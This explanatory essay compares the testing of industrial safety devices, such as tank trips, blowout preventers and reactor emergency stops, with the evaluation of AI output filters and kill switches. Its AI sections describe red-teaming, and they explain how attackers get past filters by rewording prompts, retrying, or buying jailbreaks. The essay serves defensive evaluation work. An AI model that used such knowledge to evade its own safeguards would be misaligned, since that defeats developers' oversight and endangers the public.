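# Testing protective add-ons before relying on them: from industrial safety devices to AI output filters and kill switches

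## What protective add-ons are and what it means to rely on one

A protective add-on is a device or program that people fit to a hazardous system to prevent or limit harm without removing the hazard. For example, the relief valve on a steam boiler opens when the pressure gets too high, but the fire and the steam are still there. Emergency stops on machines and gas alarms in factories are also protective add-ons.

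AI developers now fit protective add-ons too. An output filter is a program that checks what an AI model produces and blocks or flags harmful content. Many deployments also check the user's input. A kill switch is a mechanism for quickly halting an AI system or cutting off its ability to act. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes filters, monitors, failsafes and human overrides as protections that developers can use, and warns of important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world. The chemical and fuel industries have had the same worry about their own devices for more than half a century, and have kept better records of what went wrong.

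### Removing a hazard, or adding protection against it

Much of the industrial thinking about protective add-ons comes from Trevor Kletz, for many years a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz wrote that designers usually identified the hazards of a plant and then added equipment to control them. He wanted them to first try using less of the hazardous material, replacing it with a safer one, using it in a milder form, or getting rid of the dangerous equipment or operation. He called this inherently safer design.

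Two disasters strengthened the case for removing hazards rather than relying on added protection. In 1974, a leak at a plant in Flixborough, England, which held a large stock of hot, flammable liquid under pressure, led to a vapour cloud explosion. Ten years later, a leak at Bhopal in India released methyl isocyanate, a toxic intermediate that companies found convenient but not essential to store. Many of them drastically cut their stocks afterwards. An ICI newsletter illustrates the same idea with the danger of falling downstairs, where a handrail is added protection but buying a bungalow removes the hazard.

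There are intermediate options between adding a handrail to stairs and building a bungalow without them. Kletz used fire as his example. A water spray is an active measure because someone or something has to turn it on, and even then the valves may not open. Fire insulation is passive, so it needs no switching on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. Using a non-flammable material removes the possibility of fire. The usual ranking of safety measures puts removing the hazard first, followed by passive protection, active devices, and finally procedures that depend on people doing the right thing. The British safety regulator HSE holds that fitting protective systems does not excuse a company from considering inherent safety.

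The reason for the ranking is that when an add-on fails, the hazard is still there at full size. Add-ons also bring extra parts that can break. One of the Kletz maxims in The Chemical Engineer's *Words from the Wise* (2022) is that complication creates opportunities for equipment failure and human error.

Still, Kletz described his suggestions as aims and did not expect any of them to work everywhere. A fuel depot, for example, has to store fuel. AI developers face a similar difficulty. They can remove harmful material from the data a model learns from, which is roughly like storing less of a toxic chemical, but Bengio and colleagues point out that these datasets are too large for anyone to be sure of finding all of it. Some dangerous abilities are also the useful ones. Skill at writing software, for instance, helps honest customers but could also help attackers. So the hazard often remains,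 and people add protection against it.

### Detect, decide, act

Active add-ons work in the same three steps. Goteti's *How and When Do I Validate, Proof Test and Re-Validate My SIS* divides an industrial safety function into a sensor that detects a condition, a logic solver that determines whether the condition is unsafe, and an actuator that carries out the logic solver's command. A high-level trip, which stops the flow into a tank before the tank overflows, has all three parts, and filters and kill switches fit the same scheme.

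| Step | High-level trip on a fuel tank | Output filter | Kill switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | A sensor near the top of the tank responds to the rising fuel | A program takes in the model's answer | A monitoring program or a person notices dangerous behaviour |
| Decide | A controller compares the signal with a set level | A classifier scores the answer, and a rule compares the score with a threshold | A person, or a rule fixed in advance, orders the halt |
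| Act | A valve closes or a pump stops | Software withholds the answer or flags it for review | Software or staff stop the running processes or withdraw the system's access |

A protective device fails if any step in it fails, and one of those steps may be a person. ICI's *The Man in the Middle*, a newsletter of May 1979, describes an alarm that prompts an operator to close a valve. If staff test the alarm regularly and it has to sound about once a year, it fails roughly one time in 50. An operator in a busy control room closes the wrong valve, or fails to close the right one within ten minutes or so, perhaps one time in ten. In a quiet control room, the estimate falls to one in a hundred. These figures were working assumptions for design, and the newsletter invited readers to substitute better ones. On these assumptions, a better alarm would help little in a busy control room, because the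 operator is much more likely to fail than the alarm. A kill switch that waits for a person to decide is also limited by how reliably that person acts.

### What can go wrong at the tank

A demand is an occasion on which the add-on must act to prevent harm. Demands can be rare. When a petrol tank is filled from a pipeline, for example, on most days the operator stops the flow in time and the trip doesn't have to act. ICI gave typical figures for a controller whose failure lets a temperature or pressure run high. The controller fails once in two years and the operator catches the problem nine times out of ten, so the trip faces a demand about once in 20 years.

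A dangerous failure is a fault that leaves the add-on unable to act on a demand, such as a seized float or a valve stuck open. A false activation occurs when the add-on acts without a hazard, as when the trip closes the valve on a half-empty tank or an output filter blocks a harmless answer. Only some false activations come from faults in the device. ICI's *Checks and Inspections*, a newsletter of November 1981, describes a company that had frequent false alarms from an automatic sprinkler system and took some time to discover that a cleaner had been filling his bucket from the test valve. People notice a false activation because something stops or a bell rings, but a dangerous failure gives no such signal.

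An add-on can also work as designed but act too late. Detection, decision and action must all happen within the response-time limit, which is the time between the start of a dangerous event and the last point at which acting can still prevent the harm. *Do your shutoff systems actually work?* (2008), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes a small chemical tank that overflowed after its level control malfunctioned, even though the high-level switch tripped as it should. The pump and shutoff valve were too far away, and the liquid already in the pipe beyond the valve was enough to cause the spill. Moving the valve closer to the tank or the switch lower down would have helped, whereas a better valve of the same kind in the same place would have made no difference.

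The margin must be wider where a person has to act. AIChE (2023) describes a review of a flammable-liquid tank farm at which an engineer conceded that the high-high alarm, the last warning before an overflow, was set at 99% of the tank's height. If the tank were ten metres tall and the level rose one metre an hour, the remaining ten centimetres would give someone six minutes to hear the alarm, work out what it means and stop the flow. ICI allowed its busy operator ten minutes and still expected one failure in ten.

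### Four questions that people confuse

Asking whether a protective add-on works can mean at least four things, and people easily mistake a good answer to one for an answer to the others.

A manufacturer's test or a certificate can establish whether a device matches its specification before it reaches the plant, but little else. Goteti gives the example of a programmable logic solver with an independent certificate for the second-highest of four reliability levels. The certified solver can still fail in use if the plant's own engineers write the application program badly. For example, they might program it to trip on a signal from one sensor out of two when the plant needed agreement between two out of three.

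Validation means showing by test and analysis that the installed add-on reduces the specific hazard as required. The international standard IEC 61511, which Goteti quotes, defines it more narrowly as showing that the installed system meets its safety requirements specification in all respects. The difference matters when the specification is wrong. If an alarm is specified to sound at 99% of tank height and does so, it meets its specification, but the tank may still overflow.

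An add-on may stop working after it is installed because parts wear out or because people bypass it and forget to restore it. A proof test is a periodic test of an add-on in service, meant to reveal hidden dangerous failures. Proof tests are needed in addition to validation at plant startup, because validation can't detect later failures, and a monthly test can show that a valve closes even if the valve is badly placed.

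Whether operation may depend on the add-on is a decision about reliance, which means operating at a level of hazard that would be unacceptable if the add-on did not work. The decision depends on the answers to the other three questions, how bad a failure would be, and what other protections are in place. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied stronger safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make biological weapons. If releasing such a model without the safeguards would have been unacceptable, its developer was relying on them, whether or not anyone described it that way.

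### How a device can be dead for years

A trip that is needed once in 20 years is idle nearly all the time, and the plant runs normally whether or not the trip is broken. Only a test or a real emergency will show whether it works.

In *Safety Newsletter Number 28* (April 1971), Kletz estimated how much protection an instrument trip gives when it is tested at different intervals. He wrote that most trips develop a dangerous fault every year or two, say once in 18 months. If staff test a trip every week, a fault lasts three and a half days on average before they find it. A trip that is needed once a year will then be faulty when needed about once in 150 years. With testing every four weeks, this happens about once in 38 years (Kletz printed 33, but his own figures give 38), and with yearly testing, about once in three years. Without the trip, the dangerous condition would occur every year.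 Kletz thought a trip that is never tested might as well go back to the store, because it does no good in the long run.

His failure rates are for instruments from 1971. Modern logic solvers test themselves continuously and, according to Goteti, detect 99% or more of their dangerous faults this way. But that figure covers only the logic solver, and the sensor and valve are just as necessary.

At a waterflood station in Texas, where operators inject water underground to push out oil, eight detectors were supposed to warn of hydrogen sulfide, a toxic gas. The system failed and the gas killed two people, according to AIChE's *Are Your Safety Devices Working?*. AIChE's *Inspect and test your safety systems to be sure they work!* (2021) reports that someone had left several detectors in test mode, which kept them from sending an alarm, and that signals from the others never reached the panel.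 Investigators found no record of any maintenance, testing or calibration. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England, a high-level switch could not respond when a tank overflowed in 2005.

Even simple protective hardware can fail when it is needed. After an explosion in 1956, ICI added safety bolts to a type of pump, leaving a gap of 1/32 inch so that the pump's pulsations would not load them. Nearly 25 years later, the ordinary bolts broke again, along with one of the safety bolts, and hydrocarbon leaked. The gap had narrowed or closed, and nobody had been checking it regularly.

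### What people do once they trust it

An add-on changes the behaviour of the people around it. AIChE's *Safety devices* (2016) repeats a story Kletz often told about this. Operators had filled a tank by hand for many years without incident before it had a small overflow. The operator quickly stopped it, and the investigators recommended an alarm that would also shut off the feed if he missed the level again. Supervisors then reasoned that, with the shutoff in place, he could do other jobs while the tank filled, and nobody reviewed that change. About two years later the level instrument failed with no one in the area, and the spill was larger than the first.

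The trip was an ordinary one, and such equipment fails about once in two years, according to International Fire Fighter's *Overfilling tanks disasters and prevention*, so a spill after about two years was to be expected. If the operator had kept watching, the trip would have had to act only when he slipped, which had happened once in many years, but with him elsewhere it had to act every time the tank filled. The same hardware would have made the tank safer if he had stayed, but the supervisors had come to rely on it without anybody deciding to.

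AIChE also gives the example of a volunteer on a vintage railway who judged his steam engine ready when the boiler's relief valve opened. The valve was there in case he failed to control the pressure, but he was using it as a gauge.

Human checkers cause the same slackening. ICI warned that a worker who knows that a colleague will check his work tends to take less care, while the colleague, knowing the worker to be reliable, relaxes. It claimed that the pair sometimes fail more often than one man alone. The evidence consists of cases and the judgement of experienced engineers, and includes no measurement of how often or how much people slacken. ICI also rejected the idea that automatic trips would turn operators into "zombies", because automatic equipment still needs skilled supervision. The tank story is consistent with that, since removing the supervision caused the damage.

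### The order of the work

Before anyone relies on an add-on, its testers write down what it must achieve and how fast. They then need to know how such devices fail and how some of them cause harm. With that knowledge, they can test the complete installed device against the real hazard and work out how many successful tests would justify a given degree of reliance. Industry has settled methods for this, but some of their assumptions change when the hazard is an AI system, so output filters and kill switches need their own tests. The results help people decide whether to keep the device, repair it, restrict its use or remove it. If they keep it, testing continues for as long as anyone relies on it, and somebody has to check the results.

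## Stating what the device must achieve before testing it

Before testing a protective device, the tester needs a claim that the test could prove false. Suppose the manager of a fuel depot says only that a petrol tank has a high-level trip. That statement would be true even if the trip's float had seized years ago, and an inspector could disprove it only by finding no trip there.

Such a claim includes the hazard scenario (what goes wrong and what harm follows), the demand the device will face, the action it must take, the response-time limit for that action, and the operating conditions under which all this holds. It also includes a tolerated probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the device does not do its job when a demand comes. Without that number, nobody could tell whether one failure in a hundred tests refutes the claim.

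Engineers can take most of this from the plant's drawings and procedures. The tolerated PFD takes more work, because it depends on how often demands occur, how bad the harm would be and what other protection the plant has.

### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis is the usual way to work out the tolerated PFD. AIChE's Center for Chemical Process Safety developed it with Dow and other companies in the 1990s, according to Chambers (2020) in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*. After the Buncefield explosion, British regulators and fuel companies adopted it for storage tanks, and the Process Safety Leadership Group (2009) provided guidance in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*.

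An analyst estimates how often something will start the accident, then multiplies that frequency by each existing protection's probability of failing and by the probability that the resulting spill hurts someone. If the calculated frequency of injury is higher than the company tolerates, the plant needs more protection. Dividing the tolerated frequency by the calculated one gives the highest probability of failure on demand (PFD) that the extra device can have.

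Suppose a petrol tank starts to overfill once every ten years on average. An alarm sounds, but the operator misses it one time in ten. If the petrol overflows, it ignites with people present one time in ten.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Overfills that start | 0.1 a year |
| Chance that the operator misses the alarm | 0.1 |
| Chance of ignition with people present | 0.1 |
| Fires with people present, if there is no trip | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year |
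| Frequency that the company tolerates | 0.000005 a year |
| PFD required of the trip | 0.000005 ÷ 0.001 = 0.005 |

The trip may therefore fail on no more than one demand in 200. A demand occurs only when an overfill has started and the operator has missed the alarm, which happens on average once a century. That is too rare for the depot to measure how often the trip fails, so engineers have to use its failure rate and test interval to calculate whether it meets the target.

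Engineers call the ignition factor a conditional modifier. AIChE's *Overview of conditional modifiers* uses the term for probabilities that apply after a release, and distinguishes them from enabling conditions, such as whether anyone is filling the tank, which apply to the events leading up to it. Spilled petrol can pollute a river without catching fire, so the depot would need a separate calculation for pollution, with its own tolerated frequency and no ignition factor.

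### Where the numbers come from

The tolerated frequency is a choice. Chambers explains that good practice in Britain is to set it as low as is reasonably practicable, in line with health and safety law. The other numbers are factual estimates, which analysts can get wrong.

For equipment, the starting point is its rate of dangerous failure. An ordinary control system isn't designed and managed to the safety standard, so a company may not claim a rate below one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, even if its own records show a lower one. That limit is about 0.09 failures a year, close to the 0.1 in the example.

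For human errors, the analyst multiplies the chance of a mistake by the number of opportunities. In Chambers's illustration, a depot fills tanks 50 times a year and staff open the valves to the wrong tank one time in 200. That error alone would start an overfill 0.25 times a year. Chambers says HSE does not endorse his figures for use elsewhere.

An overfill can start when a level gauge sticks, staff miscalculate the free space in the tank, the ship pumps too much fuel, or the inlet valve fails to close. Each of these causes adds to the demand on the trip. If the example also included the wrong-tank error, overfills would start 0.35 times a year and the trip would need a PFD of about 0.0014 instead of 0.005.

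Some analysts calculate each cause separately and design for the worst one. Here that would be the wrong-tank error, which on its own requires a PFD of 0.002. A trip designed to that figure would be too weak, because it has to deal with both causes. Chambers usually finds three to five credible causes in an analysis. The Process Safety Leadership Group reports that *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, HSE's review of fuel tank analyses, found incomplete lists of causes among other problems. A company that forgets a cause will set too lenient a target, and its device may then pass a test that is too easy.

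### Safety integrity levels

Engineers group the required PFDs into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The international standards IEC 61508, for safety-related electrical and electronic systems, and IEC 61511, for the process industries, use the same bands for low-demand devices, which face no more than one demand a year. Goteti also lists the corresponding risk reduction factor, which is one divided by the PFD.

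| Level | Average PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The example's PFD limit of 0.005 falls in SIL 2, but asking a supplier for "a SIL 2 trip" would not be enough. A trip with a PFD of 0.009 is also SIL 2 and would fail nearly twice as often as the depot can tolerate. The claim should include the number as well as the level.

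The number applies to the whole trip, so the PFDs of the sensor, logic solver and valve must add up to no more than 0.005. In Goteti's worked example, a modern logic solver has a PFD of about 0.0001, which would leave nearly all of the allowance for the sensor and valve.

A calculated PFD also covers only hardware that breaks at random, not systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design, software or procedures. Goteti writes that there is no mathematical way to quantify systematic failures. The standards instead recommend ways of working that make such mistakes less likely, so a device's level depends on how people designed and built it as well as on its calculated PFD.

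### When a device counts as a layer

Each protection in the calculation reduces the estimated risk, so companies have a reason to count as many as they can. The Process Safety Leadership Group allows a company to count a protection as a layer only if the protection is effective, independent and auditable.

To be effective, a protective layer must detect, decide and act in time, without help from any other layer. An alarm with its own level sensor meets this requirement only if someone knows what to do when it sounds and has a valve or pump to stop the flow. Otherwise, the alarm only improves some other layer.

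A layer is independent if whatever started the accident has not also disabled it, and if it shares no component with any layer the company has already counted. Independence matters because the layers' failure probabilities are multiplied together. If two layers each have a 0.1 chance of failing, multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 gives the chance of both failing only when one layer's failure doesn't make the other more likely to fail.

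In the worked example, suppose every overfill starts because the level gauge sticks, and the alarm takes its signal from the same gauge. The alarm will then stay silent whenever it is needed. Without the alarm's tenfold risk reduction, there would be a fire with people present 0.01 times a year, and the trip would need a PFD of 0.0005, which is SIL 3. Overlooking the shared gauge would therefore set the requirement one level too low, at SIL 2.

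People can be shared components too. If an operator forgets to stop the filling, perhaps because he is busy elsewhere, he may also miss the alarm that follows. The Process Safety Leadership Group therefore warns against automatically counting his response to the alarm as a separate layer of protection. It also does not count the reminders that operators set for themselves near the end of a fill, since these prompt the same person. It advises companies to check whether operators have come to rely on such reminders.

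Complete separation is sometimes impractical. The guidance lets a company count a layer that shares some parts with the control system that caused the overfill, but only if a detailed analysis shows enough independence. Even then, the company may claim no more than a tenfold reduction in risk.

A layer is auditable if people can keep checking that it still works. The company has to know how the layer could degrade, what to check and how often, and how to confirm that staff carry out the checks, and it has to keep the records. If a layer depends on an operator, checking it may involve watching the operator in an emergency exercise, because a training certificate does not show how quickly someone reacts. The gas detectors at the Texas waterflood station would all have failed this condition because they had no test records.

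### The claim for the tank

Now that the PFD is settled, the depot can write its claim. The height and filling rate below are those of the ten-metre tank described earlier, with the trip set at 99% of the tank's height.

> If filling continues until the petrol reaches 99% of the tank's height, the trip closes the inlet valve and prevents an overflow. It has six minutes to do so, including the time for petrol already in the pipe to drain into the tank. On average, it fails no more than once in 200 demands. This holds when petrol arrives through the existing pipeline and raises the level by no more than one metre an hour.

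A test can now disprove this claim in several ways. The valve might take eight minutes to close, or it might close in two minutes but leave enough petrol in the pipe to overflow the tank. Records might show that the trip is out of action more than 0.5% of the time.

The operating conditions matter because people change them for reasons unrelated to the trip. A new pump that doubles the filling rate would leave only three minutes. If the depot starts filling the tank twice as often, human errors will start twice as many overfills, and the trip will need a lower PFD. The Process Safety Leadership Group notes that such changes may not go through a site's modification review procedure. It also warns that a manufacturer's figures may come from an idealised environment, and that equipment on a real tank may do considerably worse.

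### The AI Security Institute's five principles

AI developers have only recently started to write down requirements of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) sets out a process for misuse safeguards, which are technical measures to stop people getting harmful information or actions from an AI system. The Institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems, including their safeguards. It also published a template that turns the principles into concrete questions for developers to answer. The process has five steps, and each requires a developer to settle certain questions:

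1. **State the requirements.** What must the safeguards prevent, which attackers must they stop, and what is the developer assuming?
2. **Set out a plan.** Which safeguards will the released system have? Some stop a user from getting harmful help, some keep attackers from using the system at all, and others keep those protections effective over time.
3. **Document the evidence.** What shows that the safeguards are good enough? Evidence can come from red-teaming, in which skilled people or programs try to defeat the protection, and from tests on existing sets of prompts. The Institute wants outsiders to gather some of this evidence or assess it.
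4. **Plan regular reassessment.** How will the developer find out if the safeguards stop being good enough, for example because someone has found a new jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to give help it is supposed to refuse?
5. **Decide whether all this is sufficient.** Do the evidence and the plan for reassessment justify saying that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them?

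The order is much the same as for the tank. The first step produces a claim, the third tests it, the fourth resembles proof testing, and the fifth is deciding whether to rely on the device.

A developer can complete the first step and still lack a claim that is useful for testing. The Institute suggests starting from a usage policy, so that a rule against using the model for malicious cyber attacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent such use. Taken literally, that requirement fails if anyone carries out a single successful attack, and no known safeguard is good enough to meet it. If the developer allows for a few failures without saying so, nobody outside the company can tell how many would be too many.

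The Institute's staff addressed this problem in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. The paper uses a worked example, written with outside researchers, to show what developers should measure and what thresholds they could set.

### A claim for an output filter

For their worked example in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) imagine a developer whose model could help someone cause large-scale harm. They calculate the risk much as for the tank, multiplying the expected number of attempts a year by the average chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage a success would do. They then subtract the harm that would happen without the model. The developer releases the model only if the remainder is below a threshold fixed in advance.

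In the model behind this calculation, a novice makes the same requests as he would to an unprotected system, but each takes longer because he first has to get past the safeguards. The longer the requests take, the more likely he is to give up before he succeeds. A filter's target can therefore be stated as the effort an attacker needs to defeat it.

Clymer and colleagues define the attacker as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they count only attempts that last more than two weeks. The budget matters because an attacker who can't find a jailbreak may be able to buy one. A claim for a filter might then read:

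> When the filter runs as it does in the public product, a person who has no relevant scientific training, and who has less than $30,000 and 100 hours to spend on defeating it, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of getting usable answers to more than 10 of 100 questions. Specialists chose the questions to cover the steps in making a dangerous pathogen. An answer is usable if it is at least half as helpful as the unprotected model's answer. The filter withholds harmful answers before the user can read them, and it blocks no more than 1 in 200 harmless requests.

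The figures here, except the budget, are illustrative, and a developer would have to justify its own. In this claim, a demand is one person's whole campaign against the filter, however many prompts it involves, and the tolerated PFD is 0.05 per campaign. A red team can refute the claim by giving suitable people 100 hours and counting how many succeed.

The filter has to act before the user reads the answer. If someone discovers a way past it, the developer has to repair it or restrict access to the model before the risk crosses the threshold. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, that happened three months after a jailbreak that worked on every question became available. They allow the developer one month to respond. Both periods depend on the harm in question, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be far too long if an attacker needed only a few days.

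Independence also matters for AI safeguards. A model may be trained to refuse harmful requests and have filters on its input and output, but a cleverly worded request might get past all three. Multiplying their separate failure rates would then make the system look much safer than it is. Clymer and colleagues largely avoid this by having the red team attack the safeguards together. They assess account bans separately and add the time an attacker would lose to a ban.

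The target for a filter rests on much weaker evidence than the target for a tank. Depots have records of stuck gauges and missed alarms, but the expected number of attempts to make a pathogen has to come from specialists' judgement. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They suggest cautious estimates but warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden developers needlessly. Even so, writing the estimates down lets other people dispute them, which they can't do with a general assurance that the model has strong safeguards.

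### Why "blocks 99% of harmful prompts" is not enough

A developer might instead report that its filter blocks 99% of harmful prompts, which resembles a PFD of 0.01, at the edge of SIL 2. But the percentage depends on which prompts the developer used. A filter can block nearly every prompt in an old collection and still miss the same requests when they are reworded.

An attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. In practice the attempts are not independent, because attackers, unlike petrol rising in a tank, learn from their failures. Once they have a jailbreak that works on every question, the filter may block almost nothing.

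On the other hand, one answer that gets through may do little harm if the attacker needs dozens, or if the answer is too vague to use. So nobody can judge from the 99% figure whether the filter is good enough, because the figure isn't tied to a particular attacker or harm.

It also includes no limit on false activations. A filter that blocked every request would stop all the harmful ones but make the model unusable. If a service receives a million harmless requests a day, wrongly blocking even 1 in 200 means refusing 5,000 a day. A developer that finds this unacceptable will be tempted to loosen the filter. The limits on missed attacks and on wrongly blocked requests therefore have to apply to the same version of the filter at the same settings.

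## How protective devices fail, and how some cause harm

With a written claim, testers know what result would count as a failure, but they still have to decide where to look for one. The trip on the depot's petrol tank could fail at the float, wiring, controller or valve, and staff who test one of these may never test the others. Engineers choose their tests using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA).

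### From failures to tests

The analyst takes the device one part at a time, lists the ways each part could fail, and works out what each failure would do to the protection as a whole. The analyst then asks how anyone would find out about the failure, and chooses a test that would reveal it. Part of the table for the trip might look like this:

| Failure | Effect | How it shows | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
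| The float seizes | The trip never detects the high level | No sign until the tank overflows | Raise the float itself and watch the valve |
| Staff leave the trip in bypass after maintenance | The controller ignores the sensor | Only if someone checks the bypass | Test the trip again in the state in which staff left it |
| The valve closes too slowly | Petrol overflows while the valve is still moving | No sign if staff only check that the valve closed | Time the closure at the full filling rate |
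| A sensor wire breaks, in a circuit that trips when it loses the signal | The valve closes on a half-empty tank | At once, because filling stops | Disconnect the wire and check that the valve closes |

The third column matters most for testing. Someone will repair the broken wire the same day, but the other three failures can stay hidden until the device is needed.

A full table can be very long, so many companies score each failure from 1 to 10 for how bad its effect is, how often it happens and how hard it is to notice, then multiply the three scores. A seized float that scores 9, 3 and 10 gets a total of 270, while a broken wire that scores 2, 4 and 1 gets 8. The totals are a rough guide, because the scores are rankings and not measurements. A fire that scores 10, 2 and 3 gets the same total, 60, as a nuisance that scores 3, 4 and 5, so an analyst who sorts by the total alone might test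 for the nuisance first.

The table can include only failures that somebody has thought of, and analysts usually consider them one at a time. Accident investigations are useful because they uncover failures and combinations of failures that people had missed.

### A switch that its own test could disable

Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot in England had a level gauge with three alarms. An independent high-level switch, set above all three, should have closed the inlet valves and sounded a final alarm. The official account is *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority (HSE and the Environment Agency), which regulates major-hazard sites in England and Wales.

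On the night of 10 December 2005, the tank was filling with petrol. At 03:05 the gauge stuck. The three alarms depended on its reading, so none sounded, and the supervisors were used to waiting for the alarms. The high-level switch did not respond either. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 05:37, and more than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded just after six. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire lasted five days.

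The switch had a lever for testing. The tank's floating lid would set off the switch by lifting a weight, and a tester could do the same by raising the lever, which then had to return to the horizontal. The lever could also drop below the horizontal, because the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had designed the switch to detect low levels as well, and testers lower the lever in that setup. On a high-level switch, the lower position had no use and disabled the device.

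The switch needed a padlock to hold its lever horizontal. TAV did not explain this to Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch. Motherwell's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and they left it off.

A periodic test could therefore disable the switch. A tester would raise the lever and see the alarm circuit work, but the lever might then end up in the lower position, where a rising lid could no longer set off the switch. To find this fault, staff would have had to test the switch again as they had left it, by lifting the weight instead of the lever. After the accident, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal into this position.

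The control room screen also showed a red emergency stop button for closing the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it. Several supervisors didn't know this, and Motherwell never tested the button. Pressing it once in a planned test would have revealed the fault.

### A ram that fired but did not seal the well

A blowout preventer is a stack of valves and clamps on top of an oil well, which a drilling crew can close if oil or gas starts to escape. The one below the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, in the Gulf of Mexico, included a blind shear ram, a pair of blades designed to cut the drill pipe and then seal the well. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people, and the shear ram did not seal the well.

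The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) gives the most likely sequence. The crew had closed a different ram, which seals the space around the pipe. This briefly stopped the flow but left the pressure inside the pipe much higher than the pressure outside. No pipe is perfectly straight, so one side of its wall is slightly longer than the other. The pressure inside pushes harder on the longer side and, if it is high enough, buckles the pipe.

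The explosion then cut the preventer's connections to the rig, which triggered the deadman, an automatic system that closes the shear ram. Part of the bent pipe lay outside the blades, so the ram squeezed and punctured it without cutting it through. Oil and gas began to flow again from a well that another part of the same preventer had sealed minutes earlier. The Board's account contradicts earlier ones, some of which the Board acknowledges it can't rule out.

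The shear ram was designed to cut pipe in the centre of the preventer. Modelling after the accident indicated that it could not have cut the pipe in its off-centre position. Until the day of the accident, the crew had also been drilling with pipe too thick for the ram to cut reliably. Anyone could have discovered this by comparing the pipe with the manufacturer's published limits. To discover the problem with off-centre pipe, someone would have had to calculate the forces or try cutting a pipe in that position, as shear-ram test programmes can do.

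The preventer's controls also had hidden faults. It had two control pods, blue and yellow, either of which could fire the ram if the other failed. Bad wiring in the blue pod had drained a battery, so the pod was dead on the day. In the yellow pod, the valve that starts the ram had two coils, either of which could open it. A wiring error made the coils work against each other, so the valve should have stayed shut when both were switched on. It probably opened only because the battery for one coil had run down. If a technician had replaced that battery without correcting the wiring, the yellow pod would probably not have fired the ram.

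An analyst who considers failures one at a time would list the flat battery as a danger but miss that it was hiding another fault. Testers also missed this at first. When they ran the yellow pod's deadman sequence three times after the accident, the ram closed each time, though with a delay on the first run. The Board concluded that the weak battery had died during the first run, which allowed the other coil to open the valve. The test equipment added to the confusion because it powered both coils when the testers thought they had selected one, and one when they thought they had selected both.

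Testers would therefore need to test each pod separately with good batteries, and to test each coil alone and then both together. According to the Board, the miswired pods could not have passed the manufacturer's factory acceptance test. Every week, the rig's crew tested the parts needed for daily drilling, but neither US regulations nor recommended industry practice required them to test the deadman. The Board warned in 2014 that the tests introduced since the accident could still miss such faults.

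### An emergency stop that could raise the power

Operators stop a nuclear reactor in an emergency by driving rods into its core to absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the chain reaction going. At Unit 4 of the Chernobyl power station, inserting the rods could strengthen the reaction in part of the core for the first few seconds.

*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains how the reactor's control rods could speed up the reaction they were meant to slow. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing section of each rod and kept water out of the space the absorber left when an operator withdrew it. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the graphite increased the rod's effect on the power. When the rod was fully out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water below it. When the rod came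 down, the graphite pushed that water out, and the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up.

Meanwhile, the absorber was entering at the top, but the core was so large that its upper and lower halves behaved almost like separate reactors. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully.

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl were testing a turbine with too few control rods left in the reactor core. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, they pressed the emergency shutdown button at 01:23:40, and three seconds later the instruments showed a dangerously fast rise in power. The surge destroyed the reactor. It is still uncertain whether the control rods inserted by the button started the surge, because the cooling pumps were slowing down and water may already have been boiling at the bottom of the core, which could increase the power in this type of reactor. The IAEA's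 advisers thought that the emergency shutdown "may well have been the decisive contributory factor", but that other faults could have led to almost the same accident.

Engineers had already measured the problem with the rods in late 1983, during start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4 itself. The chief design engineer informed the other plants and announced changes to the design, but did not make them. He also recommended a limit on how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but the plants left it out of their operating instructions. Many people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never arise.

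A test for this kind of fault has to measure the power while the rods are moving, starting from the worst position, not just check that the reactor eventually shuts down. The start-up tests had already found the fault, so more testing could have helped only if someone had acted on the result. After the accident, the rods had to start 1.2 metres inside the core, and engineers installed a faster system that inserts emergency rods in 2.5 seconds.

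The old system was slow partly because its designers wanted to avoid sudden shutdowns. This type of reactor supplied a large share of the electricity on some grids, so the system reduced power gradually in most emergencies. A Soviet commission, whose findings the IAEA published with its own, criticized the designers for judging emergency protection by how well it kept the electricity supply running.

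### Safety equipment that starts the accident

At Fermi 1, an experimental reactor in Michigan, a safety addition caused an accident when there had been no emergency. Late in the project, engineers fitted zirconium plates at the bottom of the reactor vessel as protection in case fuel melted. In October 1966, a plate came loose and blocked the flow of liquid sodium that cooled the fuel, and some of the fuel melted.

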